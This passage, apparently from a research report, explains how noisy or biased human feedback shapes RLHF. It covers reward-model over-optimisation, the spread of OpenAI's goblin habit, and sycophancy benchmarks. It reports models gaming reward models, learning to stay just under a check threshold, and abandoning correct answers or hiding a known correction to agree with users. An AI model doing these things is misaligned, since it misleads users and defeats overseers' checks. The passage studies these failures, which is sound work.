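Random mistakes are the mildest problem. Suppose 90% of people truly prefer a polite refusal to a curt one, and each label has a 20% chance of flipping. The polite refusal then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula the gap between the two rewards is the logarithm of the odds, so it shrinks from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. The polite refusal still scores higher. In general, if a share p of people prefer an answer and a share ε of labels flip, the recorded share is

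q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

which stays on the same side of one half as p as long as ε is below one half.

The noise shrinks large gaps proportionally more than small ones. With 20% of labels flipping, no answer can win more than 80% of its comparisons, so no gap can exceed 1.39, however one-sided the true preference is. A true preference of 99% gives a gap of 1.35, while one of 90% gives 1.05. The reward model therefore loses much of its ability to tell an excellent answer from a good one. Collecting more ratings of the same quality only makes the estimate of the 74% win rate more precise.

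Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, tested how well a model learns preferences when some labels are wrong. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in sets of statements with a preferred and a rejected response, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on them. When the model's internal representations of the two sides were far apart, accuracy on new examples held up well as errors increased. When they were close together, accuracy soon began to fall roughly linearly. In their theory, the number of examples needed in the harder cases grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate. This factor is about 3 at a 20% error rate and 25 at 40%.

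Errors that lean one way are more dangerous because they can reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose 60% of people would prefer a short, correct answer to a longer one if they read both carefully, but 30% of that group skim and pick the longer one. If nobody errs in the other direction, the short answer wins 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of comparisons. The reward gap between the short and long answers goes from +0.41 to −0.32, and training pushes the model towards the answer that most people would reject if they read both carefully.

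### When raters want different things

Even flawless ratings can produce a misleading reward if the raters fall into groups and the reward model has no information about who belongs to which. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. It shows that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons in effect ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

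Suppose raters compare three replies to a late refund request: refusal, store credit and approval. Of these raters, 60% rank the replies in that order, while the other 40% put credit first, approval second and refusal last. If every pair is equally common in the data, refusal wins 60% of its comparisons with each alternative. Credit wins 40% of its comparisons with refusal and all of its comparisons with approval, so it wins 70% overall, against 60% for refusal. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these results puts credit first, refusal second and approval last, an order that no rater holds. The fitted rewards also imply that 58% of raters prefer credit to refusal, when only 40% do.

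Store credit wins only because the comparison included approval, an option nobody ranks first. Without the shop's ratings of approval, refusal would have had a higher reward than store credit. Store credit might still be a sensible compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second.

Majorities can also go round in a circle. Imagine three raters:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
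|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Refuse | Credit | Approve |
| Rater 2 | Credit | Approve | Refuse |
| Rater 3 | Approve | Refuse | Credit |

Rater 3 dislikes half-measures and so ranks credit last. Two of the three raters prefer refusal to credit, two prefer credit to approval, and two prefer approval to refusal. Each rater is consistent, yet no set of rewards can match all three majority preferences, because refusal would have to score higher than itself. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting rewards are equal for all three options, which predicts a 50–50 split on every pair. If the shop collects only the first two comparisons, the reward model will predict that 80% of people prefer refusal to approval, when two-thirds prefer approval. Agreement statistics such as kappa are calculated from one pair of answers at a time, so they can't reveal a cycle like this one.

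### Remedies

Developers can give more weight to raters who seem reliable. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). RGPO starts with a guess at the better answer in each comparison and estimates how often each rater agrees with those guesses. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to the raters who agreed more often, and repeats the process until the estimates settle. Suppose two raters who are right 55% of the time choose answer A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, there is now an 86% probability that B is better, even though more raters chose A.

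RGPO then discards comparisons that it infers to be ties and modestly reduces the weight of those on which reliable raters disagree. With the method's scaling constant at 1, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88, and a three-to-two split among equally reliable raters gets 0.51.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by adding it to three methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With two of them, including the widely used direct preference optimisation (DPO), the change in win rate on two standard tests ranged from a loss of about one point to a gain of about three. The third, SimPO, did very badly on HelpSteer2 without RGPO and gained much more from it. On one test, RGPO raised SimPO's win rate with Llama-3-8B from 6% to 26%, still below the 37% the model scored before any of this training. Language models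 judged these tests, so the gains also depend on the judges' preferences.

Most of RGPO's benefit seems to come from estimating which labels are reliable. For DPO with Llama on MultiPref, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3% with the full method and to 37.5% without the weighting, but only to 35.8% without the reliability estimates. Those estimates raised the share of comparisons treated as ties from 12% to 29%. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers used each rating's position in the list as a stand-in for a person. Gains on that dataset are therefore weak evidence that RGPO can identify reliable people, and may come from discarding ambiguous comparisons.

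Developers can also change the training loss so that wrong labels do less damage. Im and Li list several such losses for DPO but didn't test them. cDPO treats every label as having a small chance of being wrong, which stops a single comparison from pushing the reward gap up without limit. rDPO tries to undo the effect of flipped labels. The idea is to run the formula for q backwards. If the shop records 74% and knows that 20% of labels flip, then p = (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 90%.

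The correction depends on knowing the error rate. If the recorded 74% was accurate and 26% of people preferred the other answer, the same calculation would still give 90% and reduce the 26% minority to 10%. The correction also fails when errors favor one answer over the other. In the example of the short answer that won 42% of comparisons, it would lower the figure to 37%, further from the true 60%.

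Reward models can also record how much people differ, but Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary ones tend to obscure it. A model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores rated two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on the better one, and still rated them 1.34 points apart when raters were strongly split. Training on every individual rating didn't fix this. They then trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer. If all raters score one answer near 1, while half score another answer 4 and the other half score it −2, the two answers have the same average but very different spreads. The new models were better at telling divided comparisons from agreed ones, with an improvement of 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

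A developer can use the spread in human feedback to make the assistant ask a question or choose the answer that the fewest people would strongly object to. But random clicking also widens the spread, so the developer can't tell from the spread alone whether people disagree or don't care.

### Does filtering silence minorities?

Methods that judge raters by how often they agree with others can treat an unusual opinion as an error. RGPO assumes that every comparison has one true preference. If 70 raters always favour the strict policy and 30 always favour the lenient one, it will tend to infer that strictness is correct and mark the 30 as unreliable, even though all of them would answer repeated items consistently. Huang and colleagues say that the inferred preference is a statistical summary and needn't be the one correct answer, but the 30 still lose influence. HelpSteer3 keeps the three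 closest ratings for each comparison, which can exclude unusual opinions in a similar way.

Some evidence links disagreement among raters to their backgrounds. Li and colleagues found that raters who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. Personal traits alone explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, while features of the prompts explained 27%, but even small differences can decide a vote on a borderline prompt.

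Ghafouri and colleagues propose judging raters by whether they repeat their own answers, rather than by whether they agree with the majority. This would keep consistent dissenters and exclude people who click at random. They found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted which PluriHarms raters were inconsistent. That is reassuring, but the analysis covered only 97 people and can't rule out small effects. A filter that is neutral between demographic groups can still favour one opinion. In their data, keeping only the more consistent half of the raters would have made the labels stricter.

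Repeating identical items is a safer test of consistency than measuring variation within a theme, because it doesn't penalise people for drawing distinctions. It is also fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 rating budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, and an "unsure" option for people who have no opinion. Twenty repeats will usually expose someone who chooses at random between two answers, because they will match their earlier choice only about half the time. But twenty is too few to rank the other raters precisely, because a rater who truly matches 80% of the time will often score anywhere from 70% to 90%. That uncertainty is a reason to exclude only the least consistent raters and to reduce the weight of the rest cautiously, if at all.

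## How do small errors in feedback become large changes in behaviour?

Suppose 55% of the shop's raters choose a refund reply with a bulleted list over the same reply in plain sentences, mostly because they are skimming. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this narrow preference into a reward bonus of 0.2 for lists. Training the assistant to maximise that reward can lead it to put a list in almost every reply.

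### How training multiplies a bonus

For a single prompt, a few lines of algebra turn the RLHF objective (expected reward minus the KL penalty) into

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*), where π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities in π* add up to 1. It doesn't depend on the model in training, so training can only change the last term. That term is never positive, so the objective is highest when π equals π* and the term is zero. Ideal training therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and divides by Z.

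If two answers differ only in that one has a list, and the list adds a bonus δ to the reward, training multiplies the odds of the answer with the list by e^(δ/β). A bonus of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 7 when β is 0.1 and by about 55 when β is 0.05.

| Share of replies with a list before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 7% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% | 45% | 86% |
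| 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% |

At β = 1, a model that starts at 50% ends at 55%, which is the raters' own rate. At smaller values of β, training raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β, which is the tenth power when β = 0.1. An error that gives two kinds of answer the same score has a multiplier of 1 and doesn't grow.

The growth is easy to miss at first. If each training step multiplies the odds of a habit appearing in a reply by the same factor, the habit takes as many steps to go from 0.1% to 1% of replies as from 9% to 50%. Someone who reads a hundred replies during the first period will probably see one example at most.

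Real training usually stops short of the ideal result. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered a reward model to give higher scores to headers, bold text and list markers, then trained a small language model against it at three values of β. For small changes, the formula predicts that halving β will double the final increase in formatting. The first halving multiplied the increase by about 1.5, and the second by 1.2. The results fit a model in which training has a hidden penalty equivalent to adding between 0.003 and 0.007 to β. The formula therefore overstates the change, especially when β is very small.

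A bonus for one feature of an answer can also increase other features. Early in training, a feature's average amount changes in proportion to its covariance with the reward, calculated among answers to the same prompt. If longer answers tend to have more headers, a bonus for headers will usually make answers longer too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used this covariance to predict the effects of editing the reward model. They predicted the right direction for all 20 of the changes with a clear forecast, and explained 82% of the size of the changes. A forecast based only on the bonuses for individual features explained 50%, and just 7% of the change in length.

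### When the score rises and quality doesn't

As training continues, the scores a reward model gives to answers can keep rising after the quality of the answers has stopped improving or begun to fall. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and scored the language models' answers with the large one.

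They optimised by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that the true reward R followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. Reward models with more parameters or more training comparisons allowed larger gains. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

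Random error in the reward model can't produce this decline by itself. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. If an answer scores two points above average, then on average one of those points comes from quality and the other from error. In general, the share that comes from quality is Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(error)). Random error therefore makes every improvement smaller than the score suggests, but it never makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues conclude that some other kind of error must have caused the declines they saw, such as scores that become misleading when the model starts to write unusual text.

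DPO and similar methods have the same problem, even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits the results of these methods, with quality measured by win rates that GPT-4 judged. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline in quality. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline can begin before the model has gone through its training data once.

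In more recent experiments with a KL penalty, quality levelled off instead of falling. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama models and measured true quality with two larger reward models. Between 41% and 66% of the improvement in the training reward had no matching improvement in quality. In one run, quality levelled off after 370 of the 600 steps while the training reward kept rising. The researchers credit the penalty with preventing a collapse in quality.

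They also compared two reward models that had learned from the same pool of comparisons and were equally accurate on new ones, at about 80%. One was built on Qwen and the other on Llama. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to invented details than to honest uncertainty. Language models trained against it made up details in 97% to 100% of questions about studies, laws and companies that don't exist, up from 83% and 95% before training. Models trained against the Llama reward model did so in 17% and 30% of cases, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. A developer who compared only the reward models' accuracy could not have predicted this difference.

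Both reward models also failed to penalise answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion, but they gave those answers no bonus. The tendency to adopt wrong suggestions barely changed during training, as expected from the multiplier of 1.

#### How much optimisation the data can support

Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true improvement that M comparisons can support. It grows roughly as

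√min(log M, K)

where K is the KL divergence from the starting model. Once K passes log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons raises log M by only 0.7.

The researchers tested the theory with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The best achievable quality rose very nearly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the achievable gain by about 40%. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted the results almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. The researchers selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a new one, and no people rated the answers.

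### Where the wrong bonuses come from

A reward model's scores may depend very little on the question being asked. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, paired similar questions that have different answers. In one pair, the first question asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow) and the second asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). Reward models built on LLaMA-7B scored the right answer higher than the other question's answer in 53.6% of cases. Guessing would achieve 50%, and people achieved about 83%.

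In a second test, the reward models had to match an answer to the right question. They scored 49.4%, while people scored about 82%. This result is less telling, because Bradley–Terry training only compares answers to the same question, so it doesn't make scores comparable between questions. Shen and colleagues raised the scores on the two tests only to 57.3% and 54.1%, but a chatbot trained with the more consistent reward model gave more useful answers.

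These reward models are old and small, but later ones are also sensitive to wording. *reWordBench* (2025) tested the leading models on a standard reward-model benchmark after changing the inputs in small ways that shouldn't have affected which answer was better, and all of them proved brittle. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) used the same test and reports large drops in accuracy after minor edits. Some of the changes were paraphrases written by other models, and the researchers checked only a small sample by hand, so a few may have altered the meaning.

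#### Testing one feature at a time

In ordinary data, longer answers may also be more informative, so it's hard to tell which quality a reward model is responding to. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, separated these features by rewriting answers. They had a language model exaggerate one of five features in an answer (length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness), then had a model rewrite the result to remove the exaggeration. They compared these two rewritten versions so that both would carry any side effects of machine rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

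The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people usually liked the lists too, so conflict was lowest there.

The training data contained milder versions of some of these preferences. When only one of two answers used jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. The conflict rate counts which answer scored higher, however small the gap, so it doesn't show how far the reward models exaggerated this preference. A reward model that had learned the 54.4% exactly would give jargon a bonus of 0.18 and choose it every time the two answers were otherwise equal. At β = 0.1, even this bonus multiplies the odds of jargon by almost 6.

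Reward models also learn clues that are specific to their training data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping samples of a dataset to compare its performance on each pair of answers when it had and hadn't seen that pair in training. In one dataset, with answers from 21 language models, the reward models relied heavily on recognising the style of the model that wrote each answer. They also memorised pairs with an obvious winner, which they could have learned to judge from general rules, and relied too much on length and compliance when judging new pairs.

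### Overused words

Chatbots are known for overusing certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated whether human feedback causes this. They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, from before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words, a 29-fold increase. "Nuanced" rose more than 80-fold, but its starting rate of 0.6 per million is only about one occurrence in the whole sample.

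To find out whether raters like the words that assistant training had made more common, the researchers recruited 400 people from countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters. The participants compared 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length. In each pair, one abstract used more of these words. The researchers excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. The remaining participants chose the abstract with more of these words in 52.4% of comparisons.

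A company checking its raters' work would find a 52.4% preference very hard to notice. If a reward model learned it exactly, the favoured version would get a bonus of about 0.1, and training would multiply its odds by 2.6 at β = 0.1 and by 6.8 at β = 0.05. However, the evidence that the preference exists is weaker than it looks. The main statistical test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, though each person gave up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but it tests whether the preference differs from zero when it should test whether it differs from 50%. Based on that analysis, 52.4% is only about one and a half standard errors above 50%.

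"Nuanced" also doesn't fit the explanation well. People chose the version in each pair that contained the word only 46.6% of the time, although they were expected to prefer it. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have become conspicuous. Assistant training also includes more than human preferences, so comparing the two versions of Llama can't isolate the effect of feedback.

### OpenAI's goblins

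OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a small reward error spread through the company's commercial models, which began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in a check of the model's verbal habits. The check found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI wasn't especially worried at that stage.

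The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, called Nerdy, had a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Mentions of goblins were therefore about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

The prompt only partly explained the mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned these creatures with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs that mentioned them.

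OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as creature words became more common in Nerdy outputs during training, they also became more common in outputs without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. One plausible reason is that the model uses the same parameters in both settings, so an update that makes "goblin" more probable after one prompt can make it more probable after others, unless training teaches the model to limit the change to the first prompt.

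The habit could also pass from one model to the next, because developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Reusing outputs changes π_ref, so any new bonus multiplies odds that are already too high. With a bonus of 0.2 and β = 0.1, a habit that starts in 1% of answers would reach 7% after one round of training. If each new model started where the last one finished, it would reach 36% after the second round and 80% after the third.

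OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex as a stopgap. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception when the creature is clearly relevant.

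This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't give the size of the reward bonus or the share of all responses that mentioned a goblin, which would help to test the explanation. OpenAI also doesn't report training a model without the faulty reward for comparison, so the evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy training is strong but circumstantial. It is even less clear how much the reused outputs contributed. The goblins did little harm, unlike the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025, and they were easy to find by searching for the word.

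### Remedies and their limits

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. If one of five gives lists a bonus of 0.2 and the others give none, the average bonus is 0.04, and at β = 0.1 the odds of a list rise by a factor of 1.5 instead of 7.4. A developer can also use the lowest of the five scores, which removes the bonus if the scores are otherwise equal. But neither method helps when all five models have learned the same error. Wang, Du and colleagues note that earlier research found that reward models built on the same pretrained model tend to make the same mistakes. Reward models that learn from the same ratings are also likely to share the raters' biases.

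Developers can use counterfactual training data to target a known error. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers without a particular flaw and had GPT-4o add that flaw to the answer that raters had rejected. They then trained the reward models to keep preferring the other answer. Average conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where conflict fell by 23 and 17 percentage points. Conflict rose by 4 or 5 points for lists and for agreement with the user, because training made the reward models penalise these features more than people did. The method also requires the developer to know what to look for, and OpenAI would have had no reason to write counterfactual examples about goblins before they appeared.

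Early stopping limits the damage from errors that nobody has identified. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping and didn't produce better answers at any given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. A developer who wants to stop at the peak needs an independent measure of quality, because the reward model's score keeps rising past the peak. A stronger penalty also limits real improvements. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the multiplier for a spurious bonus of 0.2 from 7.4 to 1.5, but it also cuts the multiplier for a genuine one-point improvement from about 22,000 to 7.4.

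Developers can also correct the reward as training goes on. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes research in which retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slowed over-optimisation, though each retraining helped less than the last. Wang, Du and colleagues instead checked a random share of answers with their more accurate reward models, and penalised answers that the ordinary reward model had overrated. Frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones. When they checked only suspicious answers, they saw early signs that the language model was learning to keep its answers just below the threshold for a check.

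Removing a faulty reward stops it from multiplying the habit further, but doesn't undo what the model has learned. The habit may also remain in stored outputs that the next model will learn from, as it did with GPT-5.5. Lowering a reward can have unexpected effects. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues reduced the score for headers, the language model's behaviour eventually changed two to three times as much as they had forecast.

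A short trial run may not reveal such problems. The same researchers ranked six edited reward models by how much they changed the gap between reward and quality. The ranking after about 30 training steps was nearly reversed by step 200, although three replacement reward models that were more realistic kept their order. The researchers recommend calculating the covariance between each habit and the change in reward before training, using about 16 answers per prompt, and again at a later checkpoint. This takes much less computation than a full training run, but they have tested it only on a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

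## What does training for approval do to answers and stated confidence?

Suppose two customers ask the refund assistant about orders that arrived 45 days ago. One asks whether she can have a refund, and the other adds that she is sure she can. The policy allows 30 days, so the assistant should refuse both. If it refuses the first customer and agrees with the second, its answer depends on what the user seems to believe. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. This is inconsistent because the customer's certainty doesn't affect whether she qualifies. Training on people's ratings could encourage sycophancy if people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

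### Counting flips

In some tests, the user states an opinion before the model answers, and researchers compare that answer with the one the model gives to the same question without the opinion. In others, the model answers first and the user then disputes the answer. The flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after the user disputes them, and the recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right.

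*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports how a Qwen model and a Llama model responded to pushback. They abandoned about 42% and 43% of their correct answers, respectively, and corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. At these rates, pushback lowers the accuracy of any model that initially answers more than about a quarter of the questions correctly.

A model should sometimes change its answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates two cases. In unsupported yielding, the model switches from a right answer to a wrong one after the user pushes back without offering new information. In rational updating, the model corrects a wrong answer after the user supplies relevant evidence. A model that never changed its answer would avoid all unsupported yielding but also never update rationally, so a developer who trains against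 sycophancy needs to check both.

A single sycophancy rate can hide this distinction. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged the answers of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to mathematical and medical questions. The challenges began with plain contradiction and added a claim of expertise, then a justification, then an invented citation. The study reports sycophancy in 58% of all cases, made up of 44% in which the answer went from wrong to right and 15% in which it went from right to wrong. *FIGS* (2026) criticises SycEval for giving both kinds of change the same label. The 15% is also a share of all cases, so it isn't a flip rate in the sense used above. If half the initial answers were right, the flip rate would be about 29%.

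A model may also change its answer just because someone asks again. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, while false counter-claims changed 15% to 34%. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, therefore replay each exchange without the pushback and subtract the changes that still occur. For example, if 30% of answers change with the pushback and 12% change without it, the pushback accounts for 18 percentage points.

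Even then, a lower flip rate may only mean that the model favoured its original answer more strongly. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) treats a flip as happening when the push from the user's suggestion is at least as large as the original answer's lead over the suggested one. If the lead is 1 in one model and 3 in another, a push of 2 flips only the first model's answer, although the suggestion moved both models equally. Comparing models or training stages only on questions with similar leads avoids this problem.

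### The first systematic study

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of sycophancy. In most earlier tests, users introduced themselves as holding certain views. Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on four more realistic tasks.

The assistants commented more positively on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution if the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negatively if the user claimed to dislike it. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often gave up correct answers, including some in which they had stated high confidence. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, which affected Llama 2 most and GPT-4 least.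 If the user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake in their analysis, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

To find out whether human ratings encourage this, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. They used these features to predict which answer the raters had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

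Ideal training at β = 0.1 would turn raters' 56% preference for agreeable answers into an 11-fold increase in the odds of one. The same raters also favoured truthful answers, and the rewards for agreement and truthfulness can conflict. That may explain the mixed results when Sharma and colleagues optimised against the reward model behind Claude 2. Best-of-n sampling made answers less likely to follow users' wrong suggestions or repeat their misattributions, while reinforcement learning increased biased feedback and misattributions.

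The researchers also tested this reward model on 266 common misconceptions, each with a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The model preferred the persuasive answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually preferred the correction, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the persuasive answer 45% of the time.

### Models of 2026

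When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported changes designed to reduce sycophancy, but the model was still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark of open-ended personal advice. More recent studies find that a model's apparent sycophancy depends heavily on which test is used.

Huang and Zhang tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short moral dilemmas. The user sometimes asserted the opposite verdict and sometimes disputed the answer without proposing another. The rate at which GPT-5-mini changed its verdict rose by 38 percentage points when the user asserted the opposite view, but by only 5 when the user mildly disputed the answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increases were 3 and 15 points. Claude Opus 5's rate hardly changed. Across ten of the models, the rankings under the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated, with an average correlation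 of −0.01.

Pushback had a much larger effect on dilemmas where the model was already undecided. When at least 4 of its 21 earlier answers had differed from the majority, the effect was nearly 40 points larger than when all 21 had agreed. But even on dilemmas that Claude Sonnet 5 had answered the same way all 21 times, an opposing opinion raised its flip rate by 17.5 points.

The moral dilemmas have no agreed right answers, so the researchers also tested the models on arithmetic problems. When a user disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. It showed its working in 70% to 91% of replies under most polite forms of pushback, compared with 15% without pushback. Most of the replies that showed working after pushback ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work, and an opposing opinion made it give up right answers more often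 than wrong ones. Most of the models ran with reasoning switched off, so the results may not hold when they think before replying.

Tests with a single objection also understate how much a persistent user can sway a model. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a mistaken user who argued for up to 25 turns. Of the 200 opening questions, 100 rested on a false factual premise and 100 on a stereotype. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which each model had accepted the premise by turns 5 and 25.

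| Model | False fact, 5 turns | False fact, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include two to eight conversations per model in which the first answer already failed to state the correct position. The simulated user never conceded and had to offer a new argument on every turn, so the results reflect unusually persistent pressure. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which may have affected its own scores. A human annotator agreed with its verdict on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

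The researchers could read some models' written reasoning, and it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the turns on which those models gave in. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, eventually agreed that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. In its reasoning, it called this claim a lie and planned a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. Lack of knowledge therefore can't explain many of these failures.

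### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In the first, 804 people read about a dispute and imagined themselves as the person asking for advice. Some read an AI reply that affirmed that person's actions, and the rest read one that agreed with the human consensus that the person was in the wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

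In both experiments, people rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9% higher, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. But the sycophantic replies also made them surer that they were in the right (by 62% in the first experiment and 25% in the second) and less willing to repair the relationship (by 28% and 10%). Cheng and colleagues (2026) later published a version in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They measured intentions, so the results don't show whether people went back to the model or failed to apologise.

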